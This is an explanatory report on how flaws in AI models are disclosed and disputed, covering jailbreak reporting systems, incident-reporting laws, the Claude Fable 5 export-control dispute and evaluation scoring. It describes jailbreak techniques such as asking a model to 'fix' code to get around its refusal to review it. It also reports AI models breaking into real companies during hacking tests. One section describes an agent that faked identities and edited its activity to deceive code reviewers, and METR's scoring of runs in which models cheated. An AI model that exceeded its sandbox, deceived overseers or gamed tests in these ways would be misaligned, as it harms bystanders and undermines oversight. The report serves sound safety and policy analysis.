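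Some evidence is illegal to possess whatever the researcher's motives. If an image model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one as proof or sends it to the developer may be committing a crime. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only one gave guidance on this, and only three let people report anonymously.

A developer may also have legal reasons not to acknowledge a report. Legal scholars have warned that a record of known risks could later help someone prove that the company was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as one reason researchers get no reply, though they don't show that it explains any particular case.

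### Proposals for a better system

The most detailed early proposal was *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper also led by Shayne Longpre. It called for standard flaw reports and agreed rules of conduct for researchers, so that a developer could quickly reproduce a finding and see that the researcher had behaved responsibly. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering a wide range of flaws and offer researchers a safe harbour. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

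FLARE-AI, which Longpre and his colleagues released in 2026, is an attempt to build the shared system. This online form asks early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, then shows only the relevant questions. It requires six answers, while existing forms have between 7 and 53 fields. It can send one report to several developers, CERT/CC and public databases. Without it, a researcher with a jailbreak that works on four companies' models may have to fill in four forms. If a report involves sexual images of children, FLARE-AI stops the submission and explains where to take the report.

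Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and had security researchers try prototypes of their reporting form on flaws the researchers had found. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also can't ensure that developers read the reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes in two stages. In the first, developers would keep reporting channels open all year for biological and hacking jailbreaks, publish the standards they use to grade reports, and share data on jailbreaks and repairs with one another. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers.

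Later, an independent organisation would take over much of this work. It would check who submits reports, grade the reports by one standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund the developers supply, and release figures on how often each model was jailbroken and how long the repairs took.

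The first stage looks achievable because Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 already does much of it. The second would solve the problem in the CERT/CC case, where companies learned of the same flaw up to a month apart. But it would also gather working jailbreaks in one place, and thieves and foreign intelligence services would want them. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, though every extra recipient still adds to the risk of a leak. An organisation that depends on developers for its funds may also hesitate to publish figures that embarrass them.

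### The government's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 created a similar-sounding "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for flaws in ordinary software. Section 2(d), as printed in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and others, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily. The deadline for setting it up was 2 July 2026, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues.

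The government wanted the clearinghouse because AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. If Claude finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use, the clearinghouse can check it and get a patch to the hospitals. But if someone finds a prompt that makes Claude attack hospitals, the order gives the clearinghouse no role, and the report has to go to Anthropic.

Some findings fall into both categories. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, needed both software flaws and planted instructions, so a clearinghouse that looked only at the software might have missed the danger. Anthropic has made separate promises to join the clearinghouse and to tell officials about serious jailbreaks.

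### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require large AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
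| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The European deadlines come from the code of practice, which developers choose to sign. The AI Act itself requires a report "without undue delay". All three deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that doesn't look at its records may not have to report for months.

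The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline, although New York's deadline is much shorter than California's usual one. California's SB 53 covers stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

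So a law like California's would not have required OpenAI to report UK AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, because nobody had been hurt. One argument for this limit is that testers find jailbreaks constantly, and an emergency office that received a report of every one would soon stop reading them. But the limit also means a developer can know about a very serious flaw for months without telling the authorities.

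California's act lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. It also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger. Outside testers aren't employees, and the act gives them no similar protection if a developer ends their access.

### When the test causes the harm

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies during tests of the models' hacking ability. All three developers had used the security company Irregular. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in closed simulations, but the machines they used had access to the internet.

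| | Breaches | How the developer learned | When the victims learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, starting in April | Its own review, on 23 and 24 July | Anthropic contacted them on 27 July and reached two | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| Meta | One company | Irregular told it | Not made public | The Information reported it on 5 August and Meta confirmed it |
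| Google | Three companies, in May | Irregular told the affected developers in late July | Google says it made sure they knew, but gave no date | The Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed it on 18 September |

Anthropic found its breaches only because OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. In four of them, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude took login details from that company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, it uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

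A tester normally tells the developer about a flaw, but in this case the developer told the tester that the test had gone wrong, and the tester then warned its other clients. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company had known that the machines were online. Both could have found out much earlier by checking the connections before the tests or watching the logs during them.

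The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had kept quiet, they might never have changed the stolen passwords. A company that loses customers' data may also have to notify those customers, which it can't do unless it knows about the theft. Anthropic contacted the victims three days after identifying the breaches, but nearly three months or more after the earliest ones.

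Meta's case is less clear. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Irregular notified Meta and that Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. The Information reported that the model had also changed the victim's internal system, which makes prompt notice especially important. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, as The Straits Times also reported. Anthropic called its own case a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Developers that can blame a contractor may be slower to ask why they didn't check the contractor's work.

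Google's case is the hardest to judge. Its Gemini model entered one company by guessing a password and two others by using login details from public online records. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the breaches because Gemini had stopped itself each time before doing further damage, which Google said meant its safety checks had worked. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google also said it had notified the authorities. Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying the company had "ensured the three entities were made aware" of the breaches.

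If all this is correct, Google did the most urgent things. Victims need to know so that they can secure their systems, and a public announcement doesn't help them do that. But the model had still broken in, even if it then stopped, and outsiders had only Google's word that it had caused no harm. At least seven weeks passed between Irregular's warning and the newspaper report. During that time Google knew of three more breaches, and disclosing them would have helped other developers and the public judge how common the problem was.

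None of the three sets of incident rules clearly required an announcement. California's definitions depend mostly on death, injury or catastrophic damage, which nobody reported here, and New York's act wasn't yet in force. The EU's rules might apply if a breach caused serious harm to property or violated people's rights, but a few hundred database rows would be a weak case. Criminal law generally punishes unauthorised access to computers only when it is deliberate, and the developers and Irregular could say they had intended a simulation.

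The testing contract is therefore the most practical place to settle who must watch the logs, who can stop a test, and who notifies victims and how soon. Victims have no say in the contract and will usually depend on the developer or the tester to admit what happened.

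## The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted the model because of a jailbreak that Amazon had found. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone and said the flaw was minor. Customers regained access on 1 July, but Anthropic and the government never publicly agreed on how serious the flaw had been.

| Date (2026) | Event |
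|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 14–16 June | Anthropic's technical staff hold talks in Washington, which end in an impasse |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
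| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### What testers had found before the release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted organisations that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that route cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. If those classifiers failed badly, any customer would have access to something close to Mythos 5.

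Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an idea of what the classifiers were blocking. In one test, the model had to build a working attack from known crashes in the Firefox browser. With its safeguards off, it succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), far more often than Opus 4.8 (8.8%). The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so these aren't success rates against real users.

UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and judged it about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 finished the 32-step attack on "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. Neither it nor any other model finished "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic defences.

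Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the safeguards. By 5 June, a public bug bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic put at roughly 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that worked on a particular task. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards and couldn't automate their attacks. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful.

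UK AISI, which received the final version of the safeguards, got further. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about offensive hacking, in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack, but were working on changes that might achieve this. UK AISI called these results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by the hours testers spent. Anthropic released the model while testing was still under way.

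Three days later, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. That is consistent with UK AISI's results, but only on a strict definition. The system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously", and UK AISI's jailbreak didn't reliably unblock the long tasks. It did work on several kinds of offensive question, so it wasn't narrow. Someone who read only that no universal jailbreak was known would probably not guess that a government team had got this far in about two days. CyberScoop noted at launch that Anthropic's announcement didn't specify whether testers had found partial jailbreaks, though the system card published the same day did.

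### How Amazon's report reached the government

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers found a way past the model's safeguards and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers.

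This version, which comes from two people familiar with Amazon, makes the warning sound almost accidental, but other reporting suggests it was more deliberate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. In Amazon's brief public account, a spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. So it is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because officials had asked.

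The best public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to repair the code instead, it complied, and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested the repairs. They put the same requests to Opus and Mythos. Ordinary customers couldn't use Mythos, so the researchers apparently used privileged access for the comparison, even though Fable 5, the product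 they jailbroke, was on sale to everyone.

Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that asking a model to repair code can help an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

In a later account, dated 30 June, Anthropic wrote that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw, which makes the report look somewhat worse. This may be one of the scripts that Moussouris describes as tests. Such code, known as a proof of concept, helps a defender confirm that a flaw is real but also gives an attacker something to build on. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought this was what had alarmed the White House, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

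### The ultimatum and the directive

Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. David Sacks, who was advising the White House, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

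If officials gave Anthropic a real choice between repairing Fable 5 and withdrawing it, the company took a large risk by doing neither. But on the Anthropic source's account, the company had only 90 minutes. Nobody could have trained and checked a new classifier in that time, so the only way to comply was to withdraw the model.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. He warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

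Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" even if that person is in the United States. The letter didn't forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls for checking nationality.

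The legal basis is doubtful. Export controls fit best when a foreigner receives the controlled item, such as a machine part or technical drawings. Fable 5 customers send questions and receive answers, while the model stays on a server. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal policy group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, particularly those that people can only use remotely. Free speech is also at issue, because American courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech. Bullock thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". CNAS notes that the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model, so no earlier case settled the question.

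### The case for restricting the model

The government had good reason to take Amazon seriously, because companies don't usually invite the government to inspect their own investments. GeekWire reported that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Sacks could fairly call Amazon a trusted partner of both sides, despite its conflicting roles. The calls from other companies made the warning harder to ignore, although the public doesn't know what those companies said or whether they had tested the model themselves.

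Officials were judging the model behind the safeguards as well as the answers in Amazon's report. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market weren't national security threats because they fell below the level Mythos had set. If a customer doing ordinary work can get past the classifiers with a simple change of wording, a determined attacker may find another that works for dangerous requests. UK AISI's partial success made this a reasonable fear. On this view, it matters little that Fable 5's answers in the report were unremarkable.

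Officials also thought it would be worse to leave a dangerous model on sale than to restrict a safe one. Customers would lose a safe model for a while, but criminals might use a dangerous one to break into banks or hospitals. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the directive "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

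Nolan relays a Semafor report of another possible reason, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would be a strong argument for acting within hours, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The government's case is weakest on Mythos 5. The directive covered that model too, but Glasswing members already had it without Fable 5's cyber safeguards, so a way around those safeguards gave them nothing new. The directive also took the model away from the people using it to repair important software.

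An earlier quarrel over access to Mythos may explain why. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access, many of them abroad. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

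If that is right, Amazon's report gave officials an occasion to do something that part of the government already wanted. Concern about who has Mythos is legitimate, and export controls address it better than they address a jailbreak. But the severity of the jailbreak would then have mattered less to the decision than the government's public explanation implied. Others suspected a political motive. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls. Sacks denied that the decision was connected to the Pentagon's separate dispute with the company.

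### Anthropic's case

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, the company said it had seen the technique find a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

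Anthropic's complaint that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" was about the lack of a written explanation of the danger. The company already knew about the flaw from Amazon and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. But without a written explanation from the government, it had to guess whether officials knew something that wasn't in Amazon's report.

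Anthropic later tested its claim about other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Taking Fable 5 off the market therefore couldn't have prevented anyone from getting these particular results.

These comparisons show that Fable 5's answers were ordinary, but they are weaker evidence of what the method could have produced on harder code. The researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, and a test that weaker models also pass can't show how much more a stronger model could do. To measure the jailbreak's danger, someone would have to try it on software whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can find, and neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test.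 Anthropic did state that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Stamos similarly told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and ask for every security flaw, and that Amazon didn't claim otherwise. The evidence favours Anthropic here, but less decisively than its list of weaker models suggests.

The demonstration of an exploit is also awkward for Anthropic. In July, the company published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. Repairing simple or already identified flaws counts as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find counts as low risk, but the company wants to block the automatic generation of exploits. Most of what Moussouris describes is clearly harmless by these criteria. The demonstration is harder to classify, and Anthropic doesn't address this when it describes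 the whole episode as routine defensive work.

In response to the fear that worse jailbreaks would follow, Anthropic said it had never claimed that its classifiers were perfect. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and relied on monitoring to catch anyone who put them to serious use. It had started keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, though some customers disliked this. Anthropic also argued that because no developer knows how to build a model that nobody can jailbreak, recalling every model with a narrow flaw would stop almost all new releases. This is a strong argument against a general rule, but a weaker one against briefly restricting a single unusually capable model.

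Anthropic's complaint about procedure is harder to answer. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law with a fair and transparent process. The Commerce Department acted about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and its letter gave no specific details of the danger. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and the government had not objected.

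### Moussouris and the open letter

Moussouris thought the report showed Fable 5 doing what defenders need it to do. Defenders have to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she argued that no developer could block the behaviour in the report without making the model worse at this work. She had seen export controls cause a similar problem. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered ordinary defensive work, and she was one of the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions.

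Her opinion carries weight because she had read the report and, as far as she knew, no other outside expert had. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. But Anthropic chose her, and she had opposed broad controls of this kind before. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that consulting her had worsened the dispute because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on whether weaker models can repair the same code.

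Stamos organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June and nearly 150 by that Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included security staff from Adobe, Nvidia, Sophos and Zoom. According to SC Media, they argued that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which isn't an offensive ability and which other models could do as well. They also warned that the directive was taking good tools from defenders while Chinese models were catching up.

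The letter is good evidence of what defenders expected to lose, but weak evidence about Amazon's finding, because Moussouris acknowledged that her co-signers hadn't read the report. The signatories also went too far in claiming that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model, and the Firefox test supports that claim. Their argument that the jailbreak hadn't unlocked those abilities was stronger.

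### How the models came back

The talks in Washington went badly at first. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. By 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies. That order makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, because vetted American organisations could have the more dangerous version while the public waited for a repaired one.

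The fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies to the technique as Amazon reported it, and Anthropic didn't say how well the classifier blocks variations.

Repeated attempts might succeed even with the original technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tried 69 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that blocks a request once will probably block it again. Dozens of blocked requests should also attract the attention of Anthropic's monitors.

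Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic did block the behaviour, but she was right that this would weaken the model for defenders. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. After the restoration, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hindered defenders while the flaws stayed in the software.

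Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led it to restrict the model. But the public has only Anthropic's summary, which includes no numbers or description of what CAISI tried. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, so CAISI's praise doesn't prove that Amazon's finding was trivial.

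As part of the resolution, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access:** for models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, officials get expanded access before release to both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's staff will work alongside them during the tests.
- **Information:** besides its promise to report significant jailbreaks, Anthropic will show officials its reports on malicious users before publishing them.
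- **Joint research:** Anthropic will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
- **A common standard:** Anthropic will work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic said these promises combined existing work with new proposals. The promises don't specify how many days of access officials will get, how much computing power Anthropic will provide or who decides whether a model advances the frontier. They don't give the government a right to delay a release. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests. Neither side announced a rule for when the government would use export controls against a model again.

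### Did the finding justify the directive?

The agreement put both models back in use and closed the gap Amazon had found, but it didn't establish whether the government had been right to act. Lutnick didn't say that officials had overreacted, and Anthropic still described the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale with its partners, too late to settle the argument.

On the public evidence, the finding didn't justify a directive so broad that it barred vetted defenders from Mythos 5 and restricted allies' citizens and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did justify testing Fable 5 further, and Anthropic could reasonably have paused the model for a few days while that happened. The government may have had better evidence than it has shown, particularly about Chinese use of the jailbreak. If so, officials had more than two weeks of private talks in which to show it to Anthropic,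 and the company still called the flaw minor afterward.

The government's response also looks odd given UK AISI's findings. Judging by the public descriptions, UK AISI's jailbreak was more serious, since it produced answers to openly offensive questions and sometimes several steps of an attack. The public system card of 9 June described it, and no export controls followed. One difference is that UK AISI's jailbreak took experts to build, while an ordinary customer could have found Amazon's by accident. That made Amazon's more urgent to fix, but not more dangerous in the hands of a capable attacker. In its account of the repair, Anthropic doesn't say whether the new classifier also stops UK AISI's jailbreak.

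## What testers and developers disagree about

A developer that rejects a finding may doubt that the evidence is genuine, that the test resembled real use, that the tester scored the result correctly or that the flaw is severe. After a repair, the two sides may also disagree about whether it works. They often argue about several of these questions at once, and evidence that answers one may be irrelevant to another. For example, a developer's logs can show which model wrote an answer, but not whether the answer would help a criminal.

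### Whether the evidence is genuine

Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a hacker known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its protections. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the hacker posted several screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The hacker also posted what they said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

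Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5. Someone could make that mistake innocently, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, within the same conversation. Anthropic says it tells users when this happens, but a screenshot might not include the notice. SecurityWeek doesn't report which model wrote the disputed answers, so this is only one possible explanation.

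The rest of Anthropic's reply was about severity. The company accepted that Fable 5 had written the other answers, but said they contained only general information already public. It also said the hacker had merely talked the model out of refusing, without getting past the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous requests. Even a real system prompt wouldn't prove much, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their disclosure as a security risk.

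Disputes about whether a jailbreak is authentic should be the easiest to settle, since the developer can look up the conversation. But outsiders had to choose between the hacker Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's denial. The security expert Bruce Schneier stated as fact that someone had bypassed Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*), while Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* called Pliny's jailbreak "alleged". A researcher who wants to be believed should record the account, the time and the exact model, and have someone neutral repeat the attempt before the developer changes anything.

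### Whether the test resembled real use

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with the models' safeguards off and a live internet connection. It counted 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the runs. The models involved were Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Sol.

The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports that an Anthropic agent tried to get malicious code into a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. To get past human reviewers, the agent studied real people's profiles, created false identities and sent messages asking people to approve its request. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The code stayed out only because the reviewers noticed what the agent was doing.

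Anthropic replied that the test didn't reflect its standard models, because UK AISI had switched off the normal safeguards. Anthropic also opened its own investigation. OpenAI, too, said the conditions didn't represent everyday use. UK AISI largely agreed, calling the conditions very specific, but said testing models this way was routine. It added that it hadn't told the models to behave like this and hadn't expected such deception.

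The developers' reply would be a good answer to a claim that one in twelve ordinary sessions with Claude ends in deception, but it is a weaker answer to UK AISI, which was reporting what the models had done without being told to. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers mainly to stop customers who ask for help with an attack. The classifiers also check the model's output, so they might have stopped some of this behaviour, but that would need testing.

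Some real users also work with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gives Glasswing members Mythos 5 without all of Fable 5's protections. Developers also run powerful models inside their own companies, and at OpenAI, agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. UK AISI's test conditions may be closer to those settings than a customer's chat window is.

No test will satisfy every objection about realism. A closed simulation protects bystanders, but a model may recognise it and behave differently. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce settings such as military systems or real crises, and that after recent containment failures testers should not try to. It recommends that testers publish a test's limits along with the score. UK AISI could partly answer the developers by running the same simulated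 exercise with the safeguards on and then off, which would show how much the safeguards help.

### How to score the result

Two people can accept the same test records and still calculate very different results. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes.

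The choice can matter a lot. Suppose, for example, that a model tries a 40-hour task 20 times, succeeding honestly in eight attempts, failing in six and cheating in six.

| How the tester counts cheating | Success rate | Does the model pass the 50% mark? |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 8 of 20, or 40% | No |
| Left out | 8 of 14, or 57% | Yes |
| As success | 14 of 20, or 70% | Yes |

If the model cheats at about the same rate on longer tasks, it may keep passing under the two more lenient methods long after it has failed under the strict one.

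None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for exploiting a fault in the test that a real job might not have. Leaving those runs out can also skew the result, because if the model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks, the remaining runs overrepresent easier ones.

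The choice also affects how a developer looks. A company would prefer 11 hours if it wanted to reassure regulators and 270 if it wanted to impress customers. METR was right to give all three figures, since readers would not have seen the 24-fold difference from a single one.

Testers can also report cheating as a result in itself. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful abilities, runs agents through 25 scenarios and publishes the average share of runs in which they cheated. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example. Readers can use this rate as a warning of how much the model's time horizon might depend on how testers treat cheating, though it doesn't determine the horizon.

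### Whether the repair works

A UK AISI team broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. The team couldn't properly test OpenAI's subsequent repair, so it couldn't confirm whether the repair worked.

OpenAI claims that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Even if true, this covers only jailbreaks that someone had already found, and doesn't show how long the same experts would need to find a new one. To learn that, they would have to attack the repaired version from scratch, and for longer than the first time. If they find a universal jailbreak once every six hours on average, they still have a 37% chance of finding none in any given six hours. The chance of finding none falls to 5% over about 18 hours, so they would need to search that long without success before they could reasonably conclude that the safeguards had improved.

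Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a later universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This suggests that OpenAI hadn't found a lasting solution by the summer, though it doesn't prove that the GPT-5.5 repair failed, because Sol is a different model.

Anthropic's 99% figure for its repair of Fable 5 has the same limitation. Resilient Cyber also overstates the evidence for it by writing that CAISI independently verified the figure, when Anthropic claimed only that CAISI had found the safeguards very strong.

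Testers and developers disagree partly because people expect a repair to be final. Resilient Cyber cites a mathematical proof, published in June 2026 by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. CNAS similarly argues that models learn when to refuse from examples and that no model generalises perfectly from them, but it adds that developers can still make successful attacks much harder in practice. A claim such as "the same team now needs 60 hours instead of six" would therefore be more useful than saying that the developer has fixed the problem.

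### How severe the flaw is

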